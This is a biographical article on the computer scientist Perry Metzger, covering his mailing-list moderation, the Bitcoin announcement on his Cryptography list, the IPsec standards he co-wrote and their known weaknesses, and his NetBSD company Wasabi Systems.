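# Perry Metzger: from cypherpunk cryptography to AI policy advocacy

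## The Extropians, Cypherpunks and Cryptography mailing lists

Perry E. Metzger is an American computer scientist and entrepreneur who has worked on internet security since the early 1990s and for many years moderated a well-known forum on cryptography. In 2024 he helped found Alliance for the Future, a Washington nonprofit that opposes most proposed regulation of artificial intelligence, and he chairs its board. His career spans two disputes over how far a government should control a general-purpose technology, first encryption in the 1990s and now AI. Much of his early career took place on email lists.

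An email list is an address that forwards each message it receives to every subscriber. Before web forums and social media, people in different cities who shared an unusual interest used email lists to hold a running conversation. The software ran on somebody's machine, and whoever ran the list could leave it open, so that every message went out at once, or moderate it by reading each message before deciding whether to pass it on.

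### Encryption and the policy fight of the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message using a procedure, called the cipher, and a secret number, called the key. Everyone may know the cipher, but only someone with the right key can recover the message. Each bit, or binary digit, added to a key doubles the number of possible keys an eavesdropper has to try. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a 128-bit key has far more than any computer could try. Public-key cryptography, invented in the 1970s, gives each person a public key to share and a secret key to keep. Strangers can then write to each other privately without first meeting to agree on a key, and the owner of a secret key can use it to produce a digital signature that anyone can check with the public key.

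The US government tried to keep some control over this technology as it spread to ordinary computers. Export rules treated strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to ship it abroad, and licences were easy to get only for products with short keys, commonly 40 bits. Few companies wanted to maintain two versions, so the rule tended to weaken the encryption sold in the US too. In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls. Two federal agencies would each hold half of a key to every chip, and investigators with legal authority could combine the halves to listen in. Officials feared that without such a "back door" wiretaps would stop working against criminals and terrorists. Opponents answered that a store of everyone's keys invited abuse and theft, and many of them thought the state had no right to the keys at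 all.

By 2000 the government had lost most of this fight, and Americans could use strong encryption with no back door and export it with few formalities. In *Cypherpunk ideology*, Jarvis (2021) credits the Cypherpunks, the activists on one of Metzger's lists, with the leading part in defeating the back-door plan, and citizens more broadly with weakening the export controls. Software companies, academic cryptographers and civil-liberties lawyers also opposed these policies, so it is hard to say how much the Cypherpunks contributed.

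### The Extropians list

Metzger's first list, for the Extropians, covered more than cryptography. The Extropians were a 1990s movement of libertarian technological optimists who hoped to overcome human limits, including ageing and death. The philosopher Max More was president of their organisation, the Extropy Institute. In *Extropy Institute information*, a notice to subscribers, More (1997) dated the email list to 1991 and advertised a magazine covering topics such as life extension, machine intelligence, electronic money, encryption, and how markets and voluntary associations might take over the useful functions of government.

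The evidence that Metzger started the Extropians list is a statement by More. In May 2001 a subscriber, Fehlinger (2001), told the list in *Diminishing degrees of separation* that he was amused to discover in its archive that a friend of friends, Perry Metzger, seemed to have founded it. More (2001) replied the same evening in *Re: Diminishing degrees of separation*, "Yes, Perry started the Extropians list," and pointed to the entry for 1991 in the institute's history. He added that Metzger had once been "an incredibly prolific poster" and had then gone "cold turkey".

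The list later became famous for its members. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, which introduces a searchable copy of the archive, repeats a roster from Wikipedia that includes the cryptographers Hal Finney, Nick Szabo and Wei Dai, the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known people warning of extinction by AI. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports a debate on the future of AI between Yudkowsky, More and two other veterans of the list. The roster covers many years, though, so being on it doesn't mean that someone ever argued with Metzger.

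Very little of what Metzger wrote on the early Extropians list, when he was most active, survives. *Re: Nextropians* (Yudkowsky, 1999) quotes a subscriber's explanation that the list was open only to paying members, who could not copy messages to outsiders, and that nobody archived it. In 2006, Finney regretted that much of the early discussion had been lost because of this policy of "quasi-secrecy", a remark Giulio Prisco used in a 2014 article reprinted in Turing Church's *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics*. The public archive starts in 1996, after Metzger had left, so the evidence for his views on AI and nanotechnology is a handful of messages he sent after rejoining in 1997.

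In the most revealing of them, *what to change?*, Metzger (1997) answered a question about which parts of the body people would alter once technology allowed it. He thought the question too timid, like asking someone in 1850 what colour to paint a steam tractor built in the shape of a horse. He saw little point in keeping a body if he could move into a sturdier computer system, and imagined himself as "a giant nanocomputer" adrift in space, with tiny construction robots and protective machinery all around him. He expected the species to "fragment and differentiate into a thousand directions", with some people keeping ordinary bodies, but stressed that all this was speculation, worse than a cat's guesses about human life. He discussed machine intelligence only as something a person might become, not as a rival or a danger.

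Metzger also did not treat the coming changes as a cause to work for. In a message of 30 May that year, Metzger (1997) wrote that a massive breakthrough in nanotechnology the following week would probably not change his priorities, though it might change how he pursued them. He ranked taking part in the Extropian movement too low on his list of priorities to give it a number. He described himself as an objectivist (a follower of Ayn Rand's philosophy of rational self-interest), though not a "high church" one, and said the world would be worth saving only if he personally needed it saved or could profit from saving it.

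Three weeks after Metzger wrote about a nanocomputer, Bostrom (1997), in *Hanson antiproliferation method?*, asked the list what to do if an early form of nanotechnology could wipe out all intelligent life on earth, and named world government as one possible answer. A forum with a strong libertarian streak was thus discussing whether some technologies might be dangerous enough to need control by a world government. The question of centralised control came up again in the AI debate, in which Metzger firmly took one side.

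Metzger had originally left the list because he found he was "spending more time talking than doing", he wrote in *Is "Extropian Greed" an oxymoron?* (1997). He thought too many Extropians praised capitalism without making money and praised long life without looking after their health. When he complained that hardly anyone had contradicted him, a subscriber who signed as The Low Golden Willow replied in *Re: disappointing responses* (1997) that only a thorough study of how Extropians lived could do so. That was a fair reply, since Metzger was generalising from the people he happened to know.

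### The farewell to Cypherpunks

He had made the same complaint, much more loudly, when he left the Cypherpunks list the previous October. The Cypherpunks wanted to protect privacy by writing and spreading encryption software. Eric Hughes and Tim May had started their list in the early 1990s on a machine called toad.com, according to a welcome text that May (1999) quoted in *Re: Cypherpunks @ssz.com*. The two communities overlapped. In June 1994 a reader called NetSurfer (1994) forwarded the Extropians' traffic figures to the Cypherpunks in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)*, teasing "Tim", apparently May, that the Extropians list had gone quiet since he left. Jarvis's study of the Cypherpunks archive describes a highly educated and mostly libertarian group with an anarchist streak, whose ideas came largely from May.

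Metzger (1996) posted his farewell, *Swan song*, at three in the morning on 10 October 1996, "after four or five years here". He said he was leaving then because the proportion of useful messages had fallen too low to measure "without expensive lab equipment", and because he now had two possible hosts for a replacement list on cryptography and its politics.

Most of the message is about what Cypherpunks should do. Metzger recalled that Stewart Baker, the top lawyer at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking and eavesdropping agency, had once described a nightmare in which every $20 phone and every fax machine contained strong encryption. The engineer Phil Karn had replied on the list that they now had their design specification. Metzger could not imagine anyone writing that in 1996. Four years had passed since the release of PGP 2.0, a free program that let ordinary people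 encrypt their email, and he thought "another round or two" was overdue. He wrote that Cypherpunks file lawsuits, develop protocols, write RFCs (the numbered documents that set out internet standards), start companies and "WRITE CODE, damn it!" They deploy cryptography themselves instead of waiting for others to do it, and they do not sit about "discussing warmed over theories about personal freedom".

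"Cypherpunks write code" was an old slogan from a manifesto that Hughes had published in 1993. Metzger's version was broader because it included working through institutions, by means of lawsuits, standards and companies. He had some standing to recommend this, having co-written RFCs on internet encryption the year before. He was not telling people to drop politics, but he expected working software already in people's hands to do more against the government's policy than argument could.

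The new list would be "run very tightly", and Metzger expected some people to call him a fascist for it. He wrote that people were entitled to believe that the best use of their freedom was to urinate in their own drinking water, but he would not have them on his list.

The insult reflected a real disagreement, and an awkward one for a community of libertarians. A moderator is a censor, even if a private one. He can mistake dissent for noise and may be more patient with friends than with strangers, and readers cannot judge his choices because they never see what he holds back. Cypherpunks had particular reason to dislike moderation, since they designed systems that didn't require trusting an intermediary. In his principles for the Extropians, which Turing Church quotes, More warned that forcibly suppressing bad ideas can do as much harm as the ideas themselves, and he counted on open criticism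 to sort good ideas from bad. By 1999 the Cypherpunks list ran as a "distributed remailer", spread over several hosts so that no single operator controlled it.

Metzger's side of the argument starts with readers' time. Every subscriber to an open list has to sort through the messages every day, and the people with the most to contribute are often the first to give up. His comparison to drinking water treats the list as a shared resource that a few people can spoil for everyone. Libertarians also had an answer to the charge of censorship, which is that a private list coerces nobody, because anyone who dislikes it can leave and start another. That holds only while leaving is easy, as it was for an email list in 1996, when Metzger himself was leaving to start another.

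### How the Cryptography list worked

The successor became the Cryptography mailing list. Its own page describes it as "low-noise" and says it covers the technical side of encryption, its social effects and its politics, including export controls. The moderator reviews each subscriber's message before deciding whether to forward it. He leaves out messages that are off topic or repeat earlier ones, and does not always have time to explain why. Only subscribed addresses can post, and only the administrator can see the subscriber list.

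The list changed machines twice in its first seven years. It was probably first hosted at c2.net, and an archive at MIT still files it under an address there. It then moved to Wasabi Systems, the company Metzger ran to support the NetBSD operating system. Metzger (2003) announced the second move on 14 April 2003 in *ADMIN: The list has moved*. The new machine belonged to his new firm, Metzger, Dowdeswell & Co., and the list's address at metzdowd.com still uses a shortened form of the firm's name.

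In practice, he moderated fairly loosely and had a short temper. In November 2003 he let through a few messages about junk email because they touched on anonymous remailers, services that strip the sender's name from a message. Then Metzger (2003), in *ADMIN: end of the UCE discussion*, ended the discussion, saying it belonged on another list. The list depended on one busy moderator, so messages waited when he was unavailable. In March 2008, after a few weeks' absence, Metzger (2008), in *[ADMIN] List moderation resuming*, promised to forward "highlights of the backlog", which suggests that some messages never went out. Another backlog built up that autumn. "Yes, I'm alive," wrote Metzger (2008), in *ADMIN: backlog cleared*, on 24 October, adding that he planned to bring in guest moderators before it happened again.

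### The Bitcoin announcement

A week later, someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto, whose identity remains unknown, sent the list a short message titled *Bitcoin P2P e-cash paper* (Nakamoto, 2008). It announced an electronic cash system with "no trusted third party" and linked to a paper describing the system.

Digital cash is difficult because a file is easy to copy. A digital signature proves that the owner of a coin agreed to pay it to someone, but not that the owner hasn't already paid it to someone else. Earlier schemes relied on a bank or mint to check. Nakamoto proposed that a network of computers keep a shared record of all payments in order. To add to the record, a computer must solve a puzzle that takes a lot of calculation, called a "proof of work". Each addition builds on the one before, so anyone changing an old payment has to redo the work for that addition and every later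 one. The computers accept the longest chain of additions as the true record. As long as honest participants control most of the computing power, their chain grows faster than any forger's.

Several regulars of the old Extropians list had worked on the same problem. In the Turing Church reprint, Prisco mentions Finney's RPOW, Szabo's bit gold and Dai's b-money. All three men have been rumoured to be Nakamoto, and all have denied it. Prisco suspects that Nakamoto read the Extropians list under another name, but this is a guess.

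Nakamoto sent the announcement on the afternoon of 31 October, US Eastern time, and it reached the MIT archive about 29 hours later, on the evening of 1 November. Waiting in the moderator's queue would explain the delay, although the headers do not prove it. A copy posted in *Original Bitcoin Paper Announced on Cryptography Mail List* (Young, 2015) shows that a subscriber forwarded the announcement to a Cypherpunks list about an hour after it reached the archive.

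One correspondent told Nakamoto that cryptography would not solve political problems. Nakamoto (2008), in *Re: Bitcoin P2P e-cash paper*, agreed, but thought it could "gain a new territory of freedom for several years", because governments find it harder to shut down a network that has no centre. That reply reached the archive at 12:30 on 7 November, and two minutes later Metzger sent out what he called the moderator's edict of the day. In *ADMIN: no money politics, please*, Metzger (2008) wrote, "I'm a rabid libertarian myself, but this isn't the rabid libertarian mailing list." Subscribers could discuss the protocols and whether they were practical, but not paper money, taxation or "your aunt Mildred's gold coin collection". He seems to have approved Nakamoto's political remark before ruling out further discussion of money politics.

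The edict went against Metzger's own sympathies, which is some evidence that he was enforcing the list's subject and not his opinions. It was also a small test of the libertarian defence of moderation. That afternoon Zooko (2008), an engineer with two failed digital-cash projects behind him, replied in *ADMIN: no money politics, please* and invited anyone who wanted to discuss the politics of money to another list, p2p-hackers, where the argument could continue.

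Ten days later Metzger stopped the technical discussion too. On 17 November the list carried *Re: Bitcoin P2P e-cash paper*, which Nakamoto (2008) had written more than two days earlier. In it Nakamoto promised to hurry up with the source code, since it would settle many of the questions people were asking. Less than five hours after it appeared, Metzger (2008) posted *ADMIN: end of bitcoin discussion for now*. He thought people were "rehashing things back and forth" and would do better to write papers. There could be another round once Nakamoto or someone else had posted something detailed.

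Metzger's part in the story of Bitcoin was to run the mailing list where it first appeared. He had told the Cypherpunks to write code, but he halted the Bitcoin discussion after seventeen days and asked for papers. The discussion had given Nakamoto expert questions to answer, and the halt did not keep the software off the list. Nakamoto announced the first version there on 8 January 2009, according to the index in the Satoshi Nakamoto Institute's *Cryptography Mailing List Threads*. Nobody can say whether a longer discussion would have improved the design.

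### After the Snowden disclosures

The dispute with the NSA resumed in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the agency, gave journalists many of its secret documents. On 5 September newspapers reported on BULLRUN, an NSA programme for defeating encryption widely used on the internet. Opponents had been able to fight the export controls and the Clipper chip openly because both were public policies. BULLRUN reportedly pursued a similar end in secret, partly by weakening products and standards.

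The Cryptography mailing list's *September 2013 Archives by date* (2013) lists 891 messages for the month, or about thirty a day. The disclosures didn't prompt all of them, since a long thread on the NSA's codebreaking abilities was already running on 1 September, but the reports plainly dominated the list. Metzger circulated the newspaper stories himself and opened a thread for speculation about BULLRUN. Subscribers went on to discuss sabotaged hardware, tampering with random-number generators (predictable random numbers make keys guessable) and whether a widely used family of ciphers based on elliptic curves had become suspect.

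Metzger also started a thread urging people to turn on "perfect forward secrecy" in TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. With this setting, two computers agree on a fresh key for each session and then discard it, so a spy who records the traffic and later steals a server's long-term key still cannot read the earlier conversations. This was the kind of change he had asked the Cypherpunks for in 1996, one that engineers could make without waiting for a court or a legislature. He also returned to his old job of limiting excess and off-topic mail, posting notices about volume and one headed "less Snowden, more Crypto".

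In the BULLRUN thread, John Gilmore, a veteran of the Cypherpunks, alleged that people connected with the NSA had hindered IPsec, the standards for encrypting internet packets that Metzger had helped write in the 1990s.

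## The IPsec standards he co-wrote

IPsec began as a set of RFCs published in August 1995, a year before Metzger urged the Cypherpunks to write some. It protects the packets, also called datagrams, in which the internet carries data. Each packet starts with a header giving the addresses of its sender and recipient, which machines along the route read to pass the packet on. The internet's original design doesn't hide a packet's contents from those machines or from someone tapping a cable between them, and it provides no proof of who sent the packet. The sending computer fills in its own address, so it can give a false one. A machine along the route can also alter the contents and then correct the checksum, a simple sum meant to catch transmission errors.

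IPsec added two protections. The Authentication Header (AH) carries a value that lets the recipient check that the packet came from someone who knows a shared secret key, and that nobody changed it on the way. AH leaves the contents readable, while the Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP) encrypts them. Both work on packets, so they can protect any program's traffic without changing the program.

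Randall Atkinson of the US Naval Research Laboratory, not Metzger, did most of the work of designing this framework. Atkinson's *Security Architecture for IP* (1995) set out the overall plan, and he also wrote the RFCs that define the two headers. Metzger and his co-authors wrote companion documents called transforms, which give the exact steps for using a particular algorithm with one of the headers. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open body that writes the internet's technical standards, lists four RFCs under his name on its page *Perry E. Metzger*. The page also lists a draft called draft-metzger-ah-sha, but it omits RFC 1852, the earlier version of RFC 2841. Counting RFC 1852, the total is five.

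| RFC | Date | Co-authors | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1828 | August 1995 | William Allen Simpson | Authentication with the MD5 hash function |
| 1829 | August 1995 | Phil Karn, Simpson | Encryption with the DES cipher |
| 1851 | September 1995 | Karn, Simpson | Encryption with Triple DES |
| 1852 | September 1995 | Simpson | Authentication with the SHA hash function |
| 2841 | November 2000 | Simpson | Revision of RFC 1852 |

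Metzger signed the standards from Piermont Information Systems in New York. He and his co-authors acknowledged that some of their wording came from Atkinson and that their use of MD5 and DES came largely from SNMPv2, a protocol for managing network equipment. An early draft of RFC 1828, *Authentication with Keyed MD5* (Metzger and Simpson, 1995), has "Troublemakers" at the foot of each page and includes Atkinson among the contacts.

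### How RFC 1828 authenticates a packet

A hash function turns a message of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a digest. Nobody should be able to work back from a digest to a message, or to find two messages with the same digest (a collision). MD5, published by Ronald Rivest in 1992, gives a 128-bit digest. It starts from a fixed internal state and mixes in the message one block of 64 octets at a time (an octet is eight bits), getting a new state after each block. The state after the last block is the digest.

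A bare digest would not stop a forger, who could change the packet and compute a new one. The sender therefore mixes in a secret key. In the January draft the key went only in front of the datagram. That is risky in general, because the digest is also MD5's internal state, so a forger can pick up the calculation there, add blocks to the message and get a valid digest for the longer version without knowing the key. By August, Metzger and Simpson (1995), in *IP Authentication using Keyed MD5*, had put a second copy of the key at the end:

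`key, keyfill, datagram, key, MD5fill`

With a 16-octet key and a 100-octet datagram, the sender first pads the key to 64 octets, the size of one MD5 block. The sender then appends the datagram, with zeros in place of any header fields that change in transit, and the 16-octet key again, for a total of 180 octets. MD5 always adds its own padding, which ends with the message length, to reach a multiple of 64 octets. Here it adds 12, making 192 octets, or three blocks. The first block holds the padded key, the second holds the first 64 octets of the datagram, and the third holds the remaining 36 octets, the second copy of the key and MD5's padding. The sender puts the digest in the Authentication Header but never transmits the key. The recipient repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and compares the results.

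Every product claiming to support AH had to include this method, although Metzger and his co-author had doubts about MD5. They wrote that researchers had already found collisions in its inner step, and that a $10 million machine could find two messages with the same digest in about 24 days. They did not know whether that attack would work against a hash that included a secret key, but advised anyone needing very high security to move to longer digests soon.

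The same month, the cryptographers Bart Preneel and Paul van Oorschot presented a different problem, caused by the position of the second key. In the example above, that key is entirely in the third block. With a 127-octet datagram it starts at octet 192, so its first octet is the last of the third block and the other 15 are in the fourth. An attacker who collected the digests of around 2⁶⁴ such datagrams could expect two of them to leave MD5 in the same state after the third block, and their digests would match. The attacker then adds one guessed octet to the end of both datagrams and gets the sender to authenticate them. If the guess equals the first octet of the key, the third blocks are unchanged, so the digests match again. Finding that octet takes at most 256 guesses, and slightly shorter datagrams reveal the next one. Without this method, the attacker would have to guess all 16 octets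 at once, with 2¹²⁸ possibilities.

This attack was impractical on a real network. At a gigabit per second, sending 2⁶⁴ datagrams of that size would take about 600,000 years. Adding an octet would also change the length field in the packet header, making the attack harder still. But a good design should not let an attacker recover a key one piece at a time, and the flaw was easy to fix. In *IP Authentication using Keyed SHA1 with Interleaved Padding (IP-MAC)*, Metzger and Simpson (2000) padded the datagram as well, so that the second key always started a new block. They credited Preneel and van Oorschot with the suggestion and called the attack impractical. They had submitted this revision in May 1996, but it was published four and a half years later, already labelled "Historic".

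By then the IETF had adopted a different method. *HMAC-MD5 IP Authentication with Replay Prevention* (Oehler and Glenn, 1997) made HMAC mandatory for AH. To compute an HMAC, the sender pads the key with zeros to 64 octets, combines it with a fixed pattern, puts the result in front of the datagram and hashes them together. The sender then combines the same padded key with a second pattern, puts that in front of the first digest and hashes again. The key material fills exactly one block, so it never straddles two, and the second hash prevents a forger from continuing the calculation. For the 100-octet datagram, MD5 has to process five blocks instead of three. The new transform also offered a counter so that a recipient could reject packets that an attacker had recorded and resent. Oehler and Glenn based most of their text on work by Hugo Krawczyk and credited Simpson and Metzger for the format.

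### How RFC 1829 encrypts a packet

The first encryption transform used DES, a US government standard from 1977. DES encrypts eight octets at a time with a 56-bit key. Encrypting each block separately would reveal repetition, because identical blocks of text would give identical blocks of ciphertext. Karn, Metzger and Simpson (1995), in *The ESP DES-CBC Transform*, therefore used cipher block chaining, in which the sender combines each block of text with the previous block of ciphertext before encrypting it:

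`Cᵢ = E(Pᵢ ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁)`

Here P is a block of text, C is a block of ciphertext, and E is encryption with the key. The symbol ⊕ means comparing two blocks bit by bit, giving 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree.

The first block has no predecessor, so the sender supplies a starting value called the initialization vector. Each packet carries its own vector, so the recipient can decrypt the packet even if earlier ones are lost or arrive late. DES needs a 64-bit vector, but the sender can save four octets per packet by transmitting only 32 bits. The recipient then makes the other half by flipping every bit, so in hexadecimal, 00000001 becomes 00000001FFFFFFFE. Products also had to accept a full 64-bit vector.

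The data also has to fill whole eight-octet blocks. The sender pads it until its length is two octets short of a multiple of eight, then adds two octets that record the amount of padding and the type of data inside. A 41-octet payload gets five octets of padding and these two octets, for a total of 48, or six DES blocks.

Karn and his co-authors made this transform mandatory for ESP, then explained why people shouldn't rely on it. Michael Wiener had designed a $1 million machine that could find a DES key every 3.5 hours. They called this "an extremely practical attack". To use such a machine, an attacker must already know the contents of a block or two of text. Packets usually begin with predictable headers, so changing keys often would not help. Most designs for DES-cracking machines assumed a fully known block, but in a talk two years later, *Probable Plaintext Cryptanalysis of IPSEC*,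 the AT&T researcher Steven Bellovin (1997) argued that knowing only parts of a block might be enough.

Metzger and his co-authors defended DES in one sentence, writing that despite the risks, it gave far more privacy than sending packets unencrypted. That is true against a casual eavesdropper, and computers from different makers do need at least one cipher in common. But this is a better argument for allowing DES than for requiring it. People tend to stay with whatever cipher all products support, and Metzger and his co-authors themselves did not consider DES good enough to protect information of even moderate value from an attacker with a machine built to crack it.

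They already had a better cipher, and published it a month later as an optional, experimental method. *The ESP Triple DES Transform* (Karn, Metzger and Simpson, 1995) has the sender encrypt each block with one key, decrypt it with a second and encrypt it again with a third. If all three keys are the same, the result is ordinary DES, so hardware built for Triple DES can handle both. The three keys total 168 bits, but a known shortcut that uses more memory to save time reduces the work of breaking them to that of searching about 112 bits, the combined length of two keys. That was still far beyond Wiener's machine. Encrypting only twice would have added little security, since a similar shortcut breaks double DES with not much more effort than single DES.

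### Bellovin's objection

RFC 1829 also encrypts a packet without checking whether anyone has tampered with it, a problem that a longer key would not have fixed. Bellovin (1996), in *Problem Areas for the IP Security Protocols*, showed that a separate check was needed and warned that tampering could make IPsec useless. People had often assumed that they didn't need the check, because a tampered packet would decrypt to garbage.

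The problem comes from cipher block chaining, in which changing a block of ciphertext corrupts the decryption of only that block and the next one. An attacker can therefore cut blocks out of one encrypted packet and paste them into another that uses the same key.

Suppose two computers encrypt all the traffic between them with one key, and both the attacker and the victim have accounts on them. The attacker records one of the victim's packets and one that he sends to himself between the same machines. He pastes the victim's encrypted blocks into the body of his own packet and resends it. The receiving computer decrypts the packet and delivers the victim's text to the attacker, with perhaps one block garbled, so he can read it without learning the key. The checksum may stop some attempts, but the attacker can sometimes turn it off, and otherwise needs about 65,000 tries on average.

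Bellovin also described an attack by the cryptographer David Wagner that exploited the padding rule in RFC 1829. When someone types on a remote computer, a single keystroke may travel alone in the last block, followed by five octets of padding and the two final octets. The receiving computer ignores the padding, so an attacker only has to get three of the eight octets right. He replaces the last block with one that will decrypt to a guessed character. If the guess is wrong, the checksum fails and the computer silently drops the packet. If it is right, the computer sends an acknowledgement, which the attacker can detect even though he can't read it. He could recover a typed password this way, one character at a time. The attack worked only when the headers happened to fill whole blocks, and the attacker first had to collect a lot of ciphertext whose contents he knew.

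RFC 1829 describes the cut-and-paste problem, which Bellovin had presented at an IETF meeting that spring. It thanks him for his criticism and says that such cases need an integrity check, pointing to AH. So the disagreement was about whether to leave that check to the user. A later IETF draft listed under Metzger's name still maintained that combining ESP with AH did the job "just as well" as a single method that encrypted and authenticated together, and that the single method's main benefit was to save four octets. Wagner's attack counts against that view, because it could work even with AH if AH sat inside the encrypted part.

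The working group moved towards building the check into ESP. Hughes (1996) drafted a mandatory transform that combined DES, HMAC and protection against replayed packets. The blog post *ESP without authentication considered harmful* partly credits people who simply disliked AH and wanted ESP to handle authentication instead. It also mentions later attacks by Kenny Paterson and Arnold Yau that worked against ESP without authentication.

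### What remains of the 1995 methods

None of Metzger's transforms is recommended today. The IETF now classes RFC 1828 as Historic, but RFC 1829 is still a "Proposed Standard", which is little indication of whether anyone should use it. In a note at the front of Piper (1998), *The Internet IP Security Domain of Interpretation for ISAKMP*, the IETF's leadership predicted that DES would soon stop being mandatory. Eastlake (2005), in *Cryptographic Algorithms for ESP & AH*, advised against using it.

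*Cryptographic Algorithm Implementation Requirements and Usage Guidance for Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP)* (Wouters, Migault and colleagues, 2017) sets the main current requirements. It forbids DES, including the versions with 32-bit and 64-bit initialization vectors, and the keyed MD5 of RFC 1828, which it lists as KPDK (key, pad, data, key). It advises against Triple DES. It also forbids all encryption without authentication, which Bellovin had objected to. Products must support AES, the cipher that replaced DES, including AES-GCM, a mode that encrypts and authenticates in one step. IPsec is still developing, and in August 2026 Klassert, Antony and Hopps published a new draft of *Enhanced Encapsulating Security Payload (EESP)*, a protocol that builds on ESP.

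### Gilmore's claim and the replies

John Gilmore had led FreeS/WAN, a project to build IPsec for Linux and make it easy enough for everyone to use by default. In a message to the Cryptography list, *Opening Discussion*, Gilmore (2013) recalled that NSA employees had taken part in the IPsec committee throughout, some of them as leaders and document editors. He wrote that someone with long-standing ties to the agency would occasionally suggest a change that sounded sensible to non-experts but weakened security, such as using one initialization vector for a whole session or keeping an option for no encryption. He also complained that the standard was too complicated for cryptographers to evaluate and that it required support for single DES and other weak choices. Two days later, Boing Boing's *Firsthand account of NSA sabotage of Internet security standards* (2013) brought the message to a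 wider audience.

Derrell Piper, who had written the 1998 RFC, agreed and added to the list. In *Opening Discussion*, Piper (2013) asked why the IETF had later stopped requiring IPsec in IPv6, the newer version of the internet protocol.

Jeffrey Schiller, who had been one of the IETF's two security directors at the time, disagreed. "There were a lot of people working to foul it up!" he replied in *Opening Discussion* (2013). He put much of the blame on a quarrel over Photuris, a simple method for two computers to agree on keys. Its document editor had claimed it as his intellectual property and insisted on approving any changes, so the group dropped it. The members then couldn't choose between two alternatives, so Schiller picked ISAKMP for them. He acknowledged that it was an NSA proposal but said no government had contacted him to influence the decision. He also thought an agency trying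 to sabotage internet encryption would have targeted TLS, which mattered far more, and he had seen no sign of that.

The RFCs support parts of both accounts. NSA employees did take part, since Michael Oehler gave the agency as his employer on the 1997 HMAC document. But that document replaced Metzger and Simpson's method with a stronger one. The requirement to support single DES first appeared in an RFC by Karn, Metzger and Simpson, none of whom worked for the NSA. They also required a new initialization vector for every packet, the opposite of the suggestion Gilmore remembered. The option for no encryption, which products must still support, has an innocent use for packets that need authentication but not secrecy. None of this rules out quiet interference in committee discussions, which a published standard would not show. Gilmore reported what he had noticed and the motives he suspected,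 but he had no document showing a plan to weaken IPsec.

The Cryptography list soon came under suspicion too. In October, the cryptographer Adam Back wrote in *Mail Lists In the Post-Snowden Era* (2013) that people connected with defence research often turned up in unlikely positions as chairs of standards groups. He added that a moderator could also shape a discussion by deleting the occasional message with a plausible excuse, and pointed out that the list had gone silent for about a year before the Snowden disclosures. He offered no proof of tampering, and his message appeared on Metzger's list.

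## NetBSD, Wasabi Systems and research on police radios

Metzger moderated the Cryptography list and wrote his RFCs while working in business. The firm named on his 1995 standards was Piermont Information Systems, and he was still using a piermont.com email address in April 2003. It is hard to establish what the firm did or who its clients were.

By 2000 he was also the release engineer of NetBSD, a free Unix-like operating system designed to run on many kinds of hardware. Its developers, many of them volunteers, keep changing the code, and the release engineer turns it into a finished version that other people can install. The developers keep machine-specific code separate, so moving NetBSD to a new processor means rewriting only a small share of it. The NetBSD Foundation handles the project's legal and financial affairs. One of its founders recalls in *History of the NetBSD Foundation*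 (2006) that the developers set it up around 1994 to hold the copyrights in one place and pay for servers.

### Wasabi's business

Wasabi Systems launched in June 2000 with Metzger as chief executive. In the Slashdot interview *NetBSD Support From Wasabi Systems, Inc*, he explained that companies were already building NetBSD into their products but had no central place to go for changes or help. He said he had hoped for years that someone would offer this, but nobody had.

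Since anyone could download NetBSD for free, Wasabi needed something else to sell. "We're trying to be Cygnus of this space, rather than the RedHat," Metzger said. Cygnus made its money by adapting free programming tools for particular customers and supporting them afterwards, while Red Hat was best known for selling the same packaged version of Linux to everyone. On the Cygnus model, a manufacturer with a new chip would pay Wasabi to make NetBSD run on it, and pay again for help when something broke. Wasabi would also sell CDs, mainly to keep them available. One reader pointed out that Red Hat by then owned Cygnus, so the comparison only made sense for the two businesses before the acquisition.

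Metzger also promised to release "virtually everything" as open source. He went further in a comment under the interview, writing that Wasabi would have "no proprietary products" and would keep code private only when it wrote custom software for a client's internal use. He signed the comment but posted it anonymously because he didn't want to log in over an unencrypted connection.

NetBSD's licence did not require any of this. Under the GPL, the licence that covers Linux, a company that sells a device containing a modified version of the system must offer its customers the modified source code. NetBSD's licence lets the company keep its changes secret. This appealed to device makers who didn't want to help their competitors, but it also left Wasabi free to decide how open to be. Custom work is also a slow way to grow, because each new job needs more engineers' time, while a company can sell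 a product it owns many times over.

### The question at LinuxWorld

Soon after the launch, Wasabi shared a booth with the NetBSD Foundation at a LinuxWorld trade show. Gasperson asked in *LinuxWorld* whether the company was getting too close to the Foundation for the open-source community's comfort. Three of the five members of the core group that led NetBSD's development were involved with Wasabi.

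Jay Michaelson, Wasabi's vice president, answered that the two organisations were separate. He said it would be "a really lousy business decision" to let commercial interests get in the way of the community's work. Luke Mewburn, a Wasabi developer who was standing for office in the Foundation, said he had raised the conflict of interest himself and offered to step down if it caused a problem.

Michaelson had a point about the company's incentives, since other people had written most of what Wasabi was selling. But these promises came from people with an interest in the outcome, and Wasabi could influence the project without meaning any harm, by paying developers to work on what its customers wanted. Michaelson acknowledged that the NetBSD project might never have done some of that work otherwise. The licence was the best protection, because unhappy developers could take the code and start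 a rival project, as the founder of OpenBSD already had.

In October 2001, a user raised a smaller version of the same worry, complaining that the label "Wasabi NetBSD" was confusing. In *Wasabi NetBSD*, Metzger (2001) apologised, said there was "only one NetBSD" and promised to keep the names apart. About a year and a half later, Michaelson was promoting "Wasabi Certified NetBSD" in an interview with OSNews.

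### What Wasabi built, and Metzger's departure

Much of Wasabi's early work was adapting NetBSD to new processors. In February 2002 it announced support for an Intel chip and said it would add the code to the public NetBSD source, according to LinuxDevices' *Intel’s XScale-based I/O processor garners NetBSD support* (2002). The same month it raised $2 million, including $1.5 million from the New York venture fund Newlight Associates. Intel's investment arm also invested that September, partly to develop storage and networking products with Wasabi, according to LinuxDevices' *Intel invests in NetBSD provider Wasabi* (2002).

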